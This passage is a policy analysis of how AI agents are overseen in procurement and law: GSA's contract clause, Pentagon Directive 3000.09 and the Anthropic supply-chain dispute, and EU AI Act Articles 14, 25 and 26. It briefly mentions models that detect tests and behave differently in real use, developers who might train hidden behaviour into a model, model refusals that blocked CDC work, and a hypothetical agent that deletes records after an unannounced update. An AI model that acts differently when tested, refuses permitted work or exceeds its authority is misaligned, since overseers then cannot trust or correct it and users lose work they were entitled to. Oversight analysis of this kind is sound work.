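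GSA made some concessions to contractors. The June draft had already exempted source code, model weights and trade secrets from disclosure, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause asks contractors to use "best efforts" to vet their AI subcontractors. Wiley reports that contractors can show compliance by passing the terms down to subcontractors, collecting attestations from them and documenting their own checks. Contractors must report only material violations within 72 hours, whereas the June draft covered any known non-adherence.

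GSA also changed who must accept the clause's terms. The June draft assigned duties by role, so even a developer that only published a model's weights could be covered. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called that unworkable. Under the final clause, contractors must pass the terms on only to subcontractors that handle government data, which is close to what the chipmaker Nvidia had proposed.

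That solves the problem when the integrator runs a published model on its own servers, because the developer never sees the data. It helps much less when the developer hosts the model, because the developer then receives the government's data and has to accept the terms. According to the Coalition, the big hosted services refuse to negotiate. The prime contractor, the company that signed with the government, remains responsible for carrying out the clause.

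### Refusals based on the vendor's own policies

The March draft would also have given the government a licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". Under that licence, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. The vendor would not have had to retrain the model or alter its weights.

A vendor would have had to switch off filters and instructions that enforced its usage policy, but could have left in place any refusals the model had learned in training. The sentence covered actions as well as chat, because the draft defined data outputs to include any "action produced by the AI System". If an agency told an agent to compile profiles of people who had complained about the agency, and doing so was lawful, a vendor's policy against profiling would not have been a valid reason for the agent to stop.

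The same draft gave the agency a way to intervene and the right to suspend and test the system. GSA wanted the government to have control of the system without limits set by the seller. A reasonable argument for this is that agencies answer to Congress and the courts for what they do, so a private company's policy shouldn't decide which lawful work gets done. An agent that refuses halfway through a task can also do damage. But lawfulness is a low standard for a new technology, and a vendor may know of weaknesses in its model that the agency has not found. A vendor's refusal can also be the only check on an action that nobody at the agency is watching.

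Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the draft appeared during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over "all lawful purposes". GSA then retreated, at least partly. Crowell & Moring found that the June draft limited the licence to the contract's purposes and scope and the product's commercially available features. A ban on policy-based refusals would fit badly with that licence, since the commercial product normally has the vendor's limits built in. But neither Crowell & Moring's comparison nor Will's account of the final clause mentions the sentence banning such refusals, so its removal is likely but unconfirmed.

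### Terms that bear on agents

The three versions differ as follows on the terms that matter most for agents.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Contracts for AI capabilities | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental use | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data; names agentic systems |
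| Means of human oversight | Required, with summaries of steps | Kept in some form | Uncertain |
| Refusals based on vendor policy | Prohibited | Licence narrowed; fate of the ban unclear | Unclear |
| Suspension | Until performance issues are resolved | Until performance issues are resolved | At any time |
| Weakened guardrails | Notice within seven days | Notice within seven days | Notice within seven days |
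| Conflict with commercial terms | Clause prevails | Clause prevails | Clause prevails |

The final wording strengthens the agency's right to suspend. Both drafts tied that right to performance issues, so a vendor could have argued that there were none or that it had fixed them. Without that condition, an agency can stop an AI agent because an official is uneasy about it, which is useful when nobody yet knows what went wrong. Somebody still has to revoke the agent's access after the agency uses this legal right, and the agency needs to know what happens to half-finished tasks.

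The government also "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments of the LLM" for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors of its choice. Under the drafts, it could use its own secret benchmarks. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small technology companies, complained that vendors could not tell whether their products would pass, though it accepted that publishing the tests would let companies tailor their products to them. A commenter at the July session said that models may detect that they are being tested and behave differently in real use. Keeping the benchmarks secret would not solve this problem if models could still distinguish tests from ordinary work.

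The seven-day notice applies when a material change materially increases bias, decreases "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", or degrades performance or truthfulness. For agents, the behavioural constraints probably matter most. A model update could make an agent less likely to ask before acting, so that it does more alone even though its permissions haven't changed. The notice usually comes after the change has been made. In the drafts, the seven days ran from when the contractor identified the change, which might be well after the developer made it. The Coalition warned that contractors often don't learn of model changes unless the developer publishes release notes.

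Wiley reports that the final clause's precedence term overrides conflicting contractor policies and terms of service, including terms that a user accepts by clicking a button or just visiting a website. It cannot change a separate agreement between the contractor and a model developer. If the two conflict, the contractor must persuade the developer to accept different terms, find another model or risk a breach.

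### The wider rules and the missing standard

The clause is one way to put White House policy into contracts. JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* says the March draft builds on M-25-22, OMB's purchasing memorandum. The drafts' requirements for truthful and neutral models are based on OMB's later memorandum on unbiased AI, M-26-04. The final clause drops most of that language and calls for "reasonable efforts" towards factual, objective answers. Agencies must still put M-26-04's principles into new contracts, so they should check whether the GSA clause alone meets that requirement.

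The clause binds only vendors selling through contracts that include it. GSA intended it for its government-wide contracts, such as the Schedule. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) appears to have no equivalent clause, so an agency that buys an agent through its own contract has to draft its own terms. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reports that no federal acquisition rule governs agencies' use of AI to evaluate bids, which is a separate matter from buying AI. The FAR Council was still hearing calls to set standards in late October.

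Contractors also wanted to be measured against outside standards, such as guidance from NIST. The March draft called for documentation consistent with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide rather than a specification for agents. The final clause's definitions cite NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, in connection with open-source software. The catalogue's controls on least privilege, authentication and audit logs apply to information systems generally, so an agency could also write an order that requires them for an agent's account.

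They don't settle whose authority an agent is using when it opens an employee's mailbox, or how a second agent should check that authority. NIST's 2026 request for information on agent security asked the public for views but set no requirements for vendors. A buyer can still write its own contract term. For example, it could require a separate identity for each agent, as IMDA recommends, so that the logs distinguish the agent's actions from those of the employee it works for.

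### An agent for email and records

Suppose an agency orders a $2 million AI agent from a small integrator through the Schedule. The agent reads a shared mailbox, answers routine enquiries, files correspondence in the records system and deletes messages the agency no longer has to keep. The model runs on a large developer's servers.

The clause applies because the agency is buying an agentic system that will process its data. It would probably also apply if the agency bought a similar assistant built into an office suite, since the final text names LLM-enabled productivity tools. Under the June draft, that assistant might have been exempt as a common commercial product.

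The clause limits the vendor's ability to supervise the agent with its own staff. The June draft called for automated processing "without human content review" by the vendor's staff, and the Coalition complained that it was unclear whether those staff could still check outputs for safety or quality. The final clause lets service providers, such as technical support teams, see government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. An agency that wants someone to read the agent's replies every day should plan to use its own employees or spell out the vendor's reviewing role in the order.

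Before launch, the agency can use its testing right to send the agent forged emails with instructions to forward confidential records. The agency should test the complete agent on a copy of the mailbox, because a test of the model alone would miss a fault in the integrator's deletion tool.

Once the agent is running, no reported term of the clause requires a person to approve its replies or deletions, but the agency can add that requirement to the order. For example, the order might let the agent send acknowledgements and file messages without approval, but have it move messages for deletion to a folder that a records officer empties. Federal records law may also limit deletion, and the clause doesn't override it.

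Now suppose the agency did not add the holding folder, and the developer updates the model without announcing it. The agent, which used to leave doubtful messages for staff, starts deleting them, and the integrator notices three weeks later. If the seven-day notice period starts then, as it did in the drafts, the agency may not hear about the change for four weeks. An agent that handles 500 messages a day would have processed 14,000 by then. The agency could shorten the delay by sampling deletions itself, or by requiring the integrator to keep the old model until the new one passes a test.

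When the notice arrives, the contracting officer can suspend the agent immediately without proving a breach. An administrator then disables its account. To recover the messages, the agency needs to know which ones the agent deleted. The integrator can't blame the developer if that list is missing, because the agent deleted the messages through the integrator's own tool. But if the final clause no longer requires a record of intermediate steps and the order didn't require one either, the integrator may never have kept such a list.

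The developer's standard terms could cause a different breach if they let its staff read customers' prompts for signs of abuse in ways the clause doesn't allow. The clause prevails between the agency and the integrator, but the developer has not signed it. The integrator has to obtain different terms from the developer or report a material violation within 72 hours of learning of it. If the agency terminates the order for cause, the integrator may owe the cost of removing the system. The final clause caps that liability at 25% of the affected order, or $500,000 here.

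## US military purchasing: human judgment over force and the dispute over vendor limits

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, requires its weapons to allow human judgment over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. It also refuses to let suppliers restrict its lawful use of their AI.

In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to let Claude be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department issued two designations, each under a different statute. A California judge ruled against one in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

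### The standard in Directive 3000.09

M-25-21 excludes national security systems, so the military's own policies matter more here. The main weapons policy is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. Its main standard is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment."

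The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for carrying the language over from 2012 without clarifying it. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase has been central to the US position in UN talks on autonomous weapons. A practical argument for some flexibility is that an officer planning an air strike may have hours to decide, while a ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles has seconds. But the vagueness lets the department decide for itself how much judgment is enough.

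The directive does not require an operator to approve every target in advance, because it sets out how autonomous weapon systems can gain approval. It defines these as systems that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A commander can exercise judgment earlier, by deciding where to send the weapon, what it may attack and for how long.

A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too general.

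The directive also doesn't require every autonomous weapon to have a supervisor who can call off an attack. Weapons with that feature, called "operator-supervised", are only one kind of autonomous weapon. The directive does require clear procedures for deactivating a system's functions, and its ethical principles call for the ability to disengage AI that shows unintended behaviour. This intervention requirement is loose because the directive doesn't specify how quickly a stop must take effect or whether an operator must stay in contact with a weapon after launch.

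It is stricter about scope. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

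These officials approve a type of weapon and leave decisions about individual attacks to commanders. Before development, they check that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to non-targets and has had a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check that testing has covered realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do, and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it misbehaves. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or environment change enough that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

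Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review, although they must still meet the human-judgment standard:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, by engaging equipment rather than people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again by engaging equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

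The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. The table shows how these rules apply to five hypothetical systems.

| System | Status under the directive | Senior review | What selects the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a tank chosen by its operator | Semi-autonomous | No | The operator |
| Gun that defends a staffed base from a drone swarm while an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No | The weapon |
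| Drone that searches an area for any tank of a given model and attacks it | Autonomous | Yes, twice | The weapon |
| AI agent that breaks into enemy networks | Outside the directive | No | No rule in the directive |
| AI agent that searches intercepted messages for suspects | Outside the directive | No | No rule in the directive |

The last two rows matter most for language models. An agent that handles information can affect who gets attacked or watched, but the directive does not apply to it if it is not a weapon.

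The directive sets no penalty for a breach. A weapon that fails the review cannot go ahead, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

The department does not appear to have revised or replaced the directive in 2026. In July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, was still calling for an update to the directive's definitions. Pressure to use more autonomy has grown, however, with the president's June memo on faster adoption of AI. The department is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

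### Two limits on the use of Claude

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The facts it sets out were mostly undisputed. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed work such as offensive cyber operations but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department still gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

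That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI made surveillance possible on a scale existing law was not written for.

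The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", WFMD reported. The second assurance is narrower than it sounds, because somebody activates every autonomous weapon that Directive 3000.09 covers, so a person is always involved to some degree.

The remaining disagreement was whether a supplier could write such limits into the contract. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. On February 24 he told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production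 Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3. A day later, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment and was negotiating the contract, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

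### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, it challenged his designation under section 3252 of the military code, which allows the secretary to exclude suppliers from national security systems if an adversary might sabotage or subvert those systems. In the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, it challenged his use of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

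On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. The circuit court weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Together, the rulings meant that defense contractors couldn't use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and civilian agencies could keep buying it, MeriTalk reported.

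On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She read section 3252 as aimed at covert sabotage and found that Anthropic did not meet its definition of a supply-chain risk. She also found that Hegseth had not properly considered less intrusive measures. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

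On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk in the continued use of Claude, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Lin's ruling concerns a different statute, so it does not undo this designation, and the Pentagon can still exclude Claude.

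On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request appeared undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

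### The supplier as a security risk

The government's case changed during the litigation. Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a deployed copy of Claude, or see the military's prompts. Its usage policy was a contract term that it had no technical means of enforcing. The government then told Lin that real-time access was not its true concern.

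It later argued that a developer could train the next version of its model to behave differently in ways the buyer fails to detect. This worry is serious because nobody can fully inspect a large model and testing covers only a sample of situations. At the May hearing, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Katsas stressed that it was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

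Lin answered that the department tests each new version and decides whether to deploy it, and that the department had offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Signing the "all lawful uses" term would not have removed the risk either, since Anthropic would still have trained the model.

The best reason for treating Anthropic differently is that a company that objects to certain operations has more reason than its competitors to train a model to avoid them. But Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic had tried or planned to do this. Anthropic had stated its objections openly and offered to help the department move to another supplier, and she thought it a large leap from that conduct to sabotage. The D.C. Circuit majority gave the secretary much more room than Lin did to weigh the risks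 of a new technology.

The government also had a more practical objection to Anthropic's limits. According to Michael, the company's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Lin saw this as an offer to relax the usage policy and found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in operations. Even so, a commander could reasonably object to calling a supplier during a battle. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of mission-critical AI keeps control over lawful uses.

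Refusals built into a model can also disrupt legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem.

### The supplier's case for limits

Anthropic's main argument, as Amodei put it to the department, was that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models' capabilities and failure modes and did not second-guess military expertise. A developer that has seen its model make mistakes in testing has good reason not to let it choose whom to kill.

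The argument is weaker for surveillance. Anthropic's main objection there was that the law had fallen behind, and the usual reply is that legislatures and courts should fix it. Anthropic also raised a technical concern, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Contractual limits also give weak protection when the supplier can't see how the customer uses the product. "Lethal autonomous warfare" is not one of the directive's categories, so the two sides could have disagreed about whether it included, for example, a gun that defends a base from uncrewed drones.

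None of this explains why the department needed a supply-chain designation. Lawfare argued that the government can drop a supplier through ordinary procurement law. The government answered that ordinary measures might not stop Anthropic from working as a subcontractor. Lin replied that Michael's memo had not raised this concern and that existing rules appeared to cover subcontractors.

### Human command without supplier limits

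The department's positions on human judgment and supplier limits are compatible. Directive 3000.09 gives judgment over force to commanders, operators and senior officials, all of whom answer to the secretary and the president. A supplier's contractual restriction gives some of that control to a company. After the April ruling, acting attorney general Todd Blanche said operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. GSA's March draft clause reflected the same view in civilian purchasing by prohibiting refusals based on a vendor's discretionary policies.

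But a buyer that rejects its supplier's limits has to rely on its own rules, which may not restrict the same uses. For autonomous weapons, the department requires testing and senior review, but these can lead to approval, whereas Anthropic's limit was a ban. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, so any limit on mass surveillance has to come from surveillance law and other policies.

A company selling AI for weapons should therefore expect to build controls for the customer, such as a clear display of what the system is doing, a way to deactivate it, and limits on where and when it can act. It is much less likely to keep a contractual ban on a lawful use. It can refuse the sale, though Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that the government might try to force the sale anyway.

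The supplier can also give the department its evidence. If tests show that a model often misidentifies targets, that is directly relevant to whether a weapon using it should pass the senior review. Officials can reject the weapon on those grounds without giving the supplier a veto.

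## The EU AI Act: oversight built in by providers and carried out by deployers

The European Union's AI Act places duties directly on the companies that build AI, so a public body or bank in the EU doesn't have to obtain every oversight feature through its contract. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The provider of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must assign people able to do so.

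The Act's oversight article mainly requires that people be able to intervene. It requires them to confirm an output before anyone acts on it in only one case, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment delayed them until December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and benefits, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

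### When an agent becomes high-risk

The Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says in its online FAQ that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover agents, but it describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

Under Article 6, a system can become high-risk in two ways. One is through product law: the AI is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body. The other is through its intended use. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including:

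- deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them;
- judging people's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud;
- assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance;
- recruiting, selecting, promoting, monitoring and dismissing workers;
- some police work, such as judging the reliability of evidence or profiling people during an investigation.

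An agent that rates only companies' credit is outside the list. The insurance entry mentions risk assessment and pricing but not claims, so an agent that refuses a private patient's claim seems to fall outside it too.

The provider's description of a system in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation determines the system's intended use. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an agent presented as suitable for almost anything would count as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting CVs.

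Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. Under M-25-21, a US agency can argue that AI is not a principal basis for a decision because an official makes the decision. The European Commission instead treats human oversight as a requirement the provider must meet because the system is high-risk. A recruitment agent is therefore high-risk whether it rejects candidates itself or advises a recruiter who does.

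### The exceptions for narrow tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished report;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
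- prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

The exceptions are meant for systems that don't materially influence the decision. The Commission reads them narrowly, and its examples show that even a small change in a system's function can affect whether an exception applies.

| Area | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Telling a case handler the applicant's age | Answering the handler's legal questions about that applicant's claim |
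| Benefits | Pointing the handler to the relevant laws and guidance | Flagging claims for possible fraud |
| Hiring | Scheduling interviews | Searching for candidates and shortlisting them |
| Hiring | Checking a professional licence against an official register | Scoring applicants' answers |
| Visas | Filing documents in fixed folders | Labelling documents as useful or less useful |

None of the exceptions apply to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or likely performance at work. Sorting people by age or height does not necessarily count. But an agent that predicts which claimants will commit fraud is profiling them, even if its prediction is only one item in a long file.

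Agents raise a further difficulty because they combine tasks. The Commission would assess linked components as a single system if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, and it specifically mentions agentic systems. An interview scheduler is exempt if a vendor sells it alone, but probably not if it is one function of an agent that also ranks candidates. A procedural component stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and its output doesn't shape the examination of an individual case.

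These rules give vendors a commercial reason to keep their products narrow. The provider of an exempt system must document why it is exempt and register it in an EU database, but neither the provider nor its customers take on the high-risk duties. A company could sell a scheduling agent to a thousand employers on those terms, but adding a button that suggests the best candidates would trigger all the high-risk duties.

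Under the Act, as under M-25-21, whether an agent is exempt depends on its influence on decisions, not on how many tools it has. An agent that files documents across six databases may be exempt.

The obvious weakness is that providers classify their own systems. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can check a classification, order corrections and penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the duties. The guidelines will help them do this, but are not binding, and the Commission has published only a draft. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, predicts a final version by the end of 2026.

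### What Article 14 requires of the provider

The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page begins by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse.

Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". An agent that acts alone for hours therefore needs stronger measures than one that drafts a letter and waits for approval. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider might build a queue that holds rejections and tell the deployer how often to inspect it.

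Article 14(4) then lists five things that the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance.
2. Remain aware of possible automation bias.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
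5. Intervene in its operation, or halt it with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but it doesn't set a rate at which overseers must catch errors. An on-screen warning might be enough to meet the wording, although it may do little to help a reviewer who has 200 files to finish that day.

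The safe-state requirement is harder to meet for an agent than for a model that produces a score. If someone stops a benefits agent after it has cancelled a claimant's old payment but before it has started the new one, the claimant gets nothing. The provider has to design the sequence so that a halt at any step leaves the claimant with one of the two payments.

Article 14(5) adds a check for remote biometric identification, which typically means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If EU or national lawmakers consider this check disproportionate, they can drop it for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

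### Does the Act require approval of each action?

The two-person check is the only requirement in Article 14 that people approve an action before it is taken. The legislature therefore knew how to require such approval, but did not require it for other high-risk systems.

The list of five abilities supports this reading, because being able to override an output is different from having to consider every one. Article 14(4) also describes automation bias as a particular concern for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, which implies that some other high-risk systems make decisions themselves.

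One could reasonably argue the opposite, because a right to disregard an output is of little use if the output takes effect before anyone sees it. But Article 14(4) also mentions reversing an output, which someone can do afterwards. If reversal is impossible and the harm would be serious, the duty to choose commensurate measures could amount to a duty to require approval. Even then, approval may not be the best measure. An agent that dispatches ambulances can't undo a bad choice, but holding every dispatch for approval could also lead to deaths, so it may be better to have a dispatcher who watches live and can redirect the crew.

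A provider can also make approval compulsory where Article 14 does not, because Article 26 obliges the deployer to follow the provider's instructions. If the instructions for a lending agent require a loan officer to approve every refusal, a bank that switches that step off is breaking the law.

Other laws may require a human decision. The main one is the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, whose Article 22 limits decisions made solely by machines.

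### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's side. Besides following the instructions, a deployer of a high-risk system must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise;
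- tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them;
- inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work.

A deployer that has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed must suspend its use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The duty to suspend strengthens the overseer's authority, since an employee who can correct a bad output but can't get the agent switched off has little control over it.

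A financial institution satisfies the monitoring duty by following the internal-governance rules in EU financial law, and it can keep the logs with the records it must already keep under that law.

Public bodies have extra duties. They must register their use of high-risk systems, and may not use a system they find is missing from the EU database. Under Article 27, they must complete a fundamental-rights impact assessment before deployment. The assessment duty also applies to private organisations that provide public services, and to deployers of AI for consumer credit scoring or life and health insurance pricing. The assessment covers how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it may harm, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong.

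The Commission published a draft template for this assessment in November 2026. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), deployers will have to use the final version, send the results to the market surveillance authority, and update the assessment when relevant facts change. An agency that gives its AI agent a new tool for issuing payments would probably have to revisit the assessment.

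Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the main provider and deployer duties, with lower ceilings for small companies. Each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Suppose a bank licenses a general-purpose office agent, then uses it to score people applying for personal loans. The agent wasn't high-risk when the vendor sold it, but the bank has changed its intended purpose to one listed in Annex III. Under Article 25, that makes the bank the provider of a high-risk system. A deployer also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

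Besides supervising its staff, the bank now needs a risk management system, technical documentation, data quality controls and a conformity assessment, which formally checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also make it possible for people to oversee the agent, as Article 14 requires, even though another company trained the model and may run it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the 2026 amendment requires the original vendor's help to include technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The vendor does not have to give this help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

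That exemption is easy for vendors of general-purpose agents to use, so buyers should check the terms for it before they build anything. The Commission's draft guidelines would limit it somewhat. If a vendor prohibits high-risk uses in its terms but promotes them in its marketing, its product may count as high-risk from the start.

It isn't clear how much a deployer has to do before it counts as having modified a system's purpose. Permanently connecting the agent to the loan system looks like a modification. One loan officer pasting an application into the agent is a harder case, even though the borrower may suffer the same harm. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, stresses that AI systems change often and can become high-risk when someone applies them to a new purpose.

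### Contract terms for public buyers

Public buyers in Europe can also use the EU model contractual clauses for AI. A Commission-supported community of public purchasers developed the clauses and issued a revised version in March 2025. A full set covers high-risk systems, and a lighter set covers other AI. The full set turns many of the provider's duties under the Act, including human oversight, into promises the supplier makes to the buyer.

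The clauses are voluntary and cover only AI-specific matters. The buyer attaches them to a main contract that covers price, liability and other usual terms. They are separate from the model terms that Article 25 allows the EU's AI Office to draft for contracts between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers.

Such clauses are useful even though the Act binds providers directly. They let a customer refuse delivery of a system with a badly designed stop button, while a regulator may take years to act. They can also require the oversight features before the statutory duties begin.

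### The delay and what it leaves in force

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them by 16 months, and the rules for AI in regulated products by 12 months. The regulation gives two main reasons: technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies and procedures for assessing compliance.

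Article 14 applies from December 2, 2027, to Annex III systems and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The duties in Articles 26 and 27 apply from the same dates.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. If the system is intended for use by public authorities, however, its provider and deployer must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design stays the same. This exemption could encourage vendors to launch before the rules apply, but an agent may not stay exempt for long. Vendors often replace an agent's underlying model or add tools, and either change might be significant enough to bring the agent under the rules.

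The delay did not suspend the rest of the Act. Its prohibitions apply even when a human oversees the system. Eight have applied since February 2025, including bans on social scoring, on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools (with medical and safety exceptions), and on some predictions of who will commit a crime. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists a ninth that applies from December 2026, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual imagery of people without their consent.

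Transparency rules began to apply on August 2, 2026, and the Commission and national authorities started enforcement the same day, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). An agent that deals with the public must generally disclose that it is an AI.

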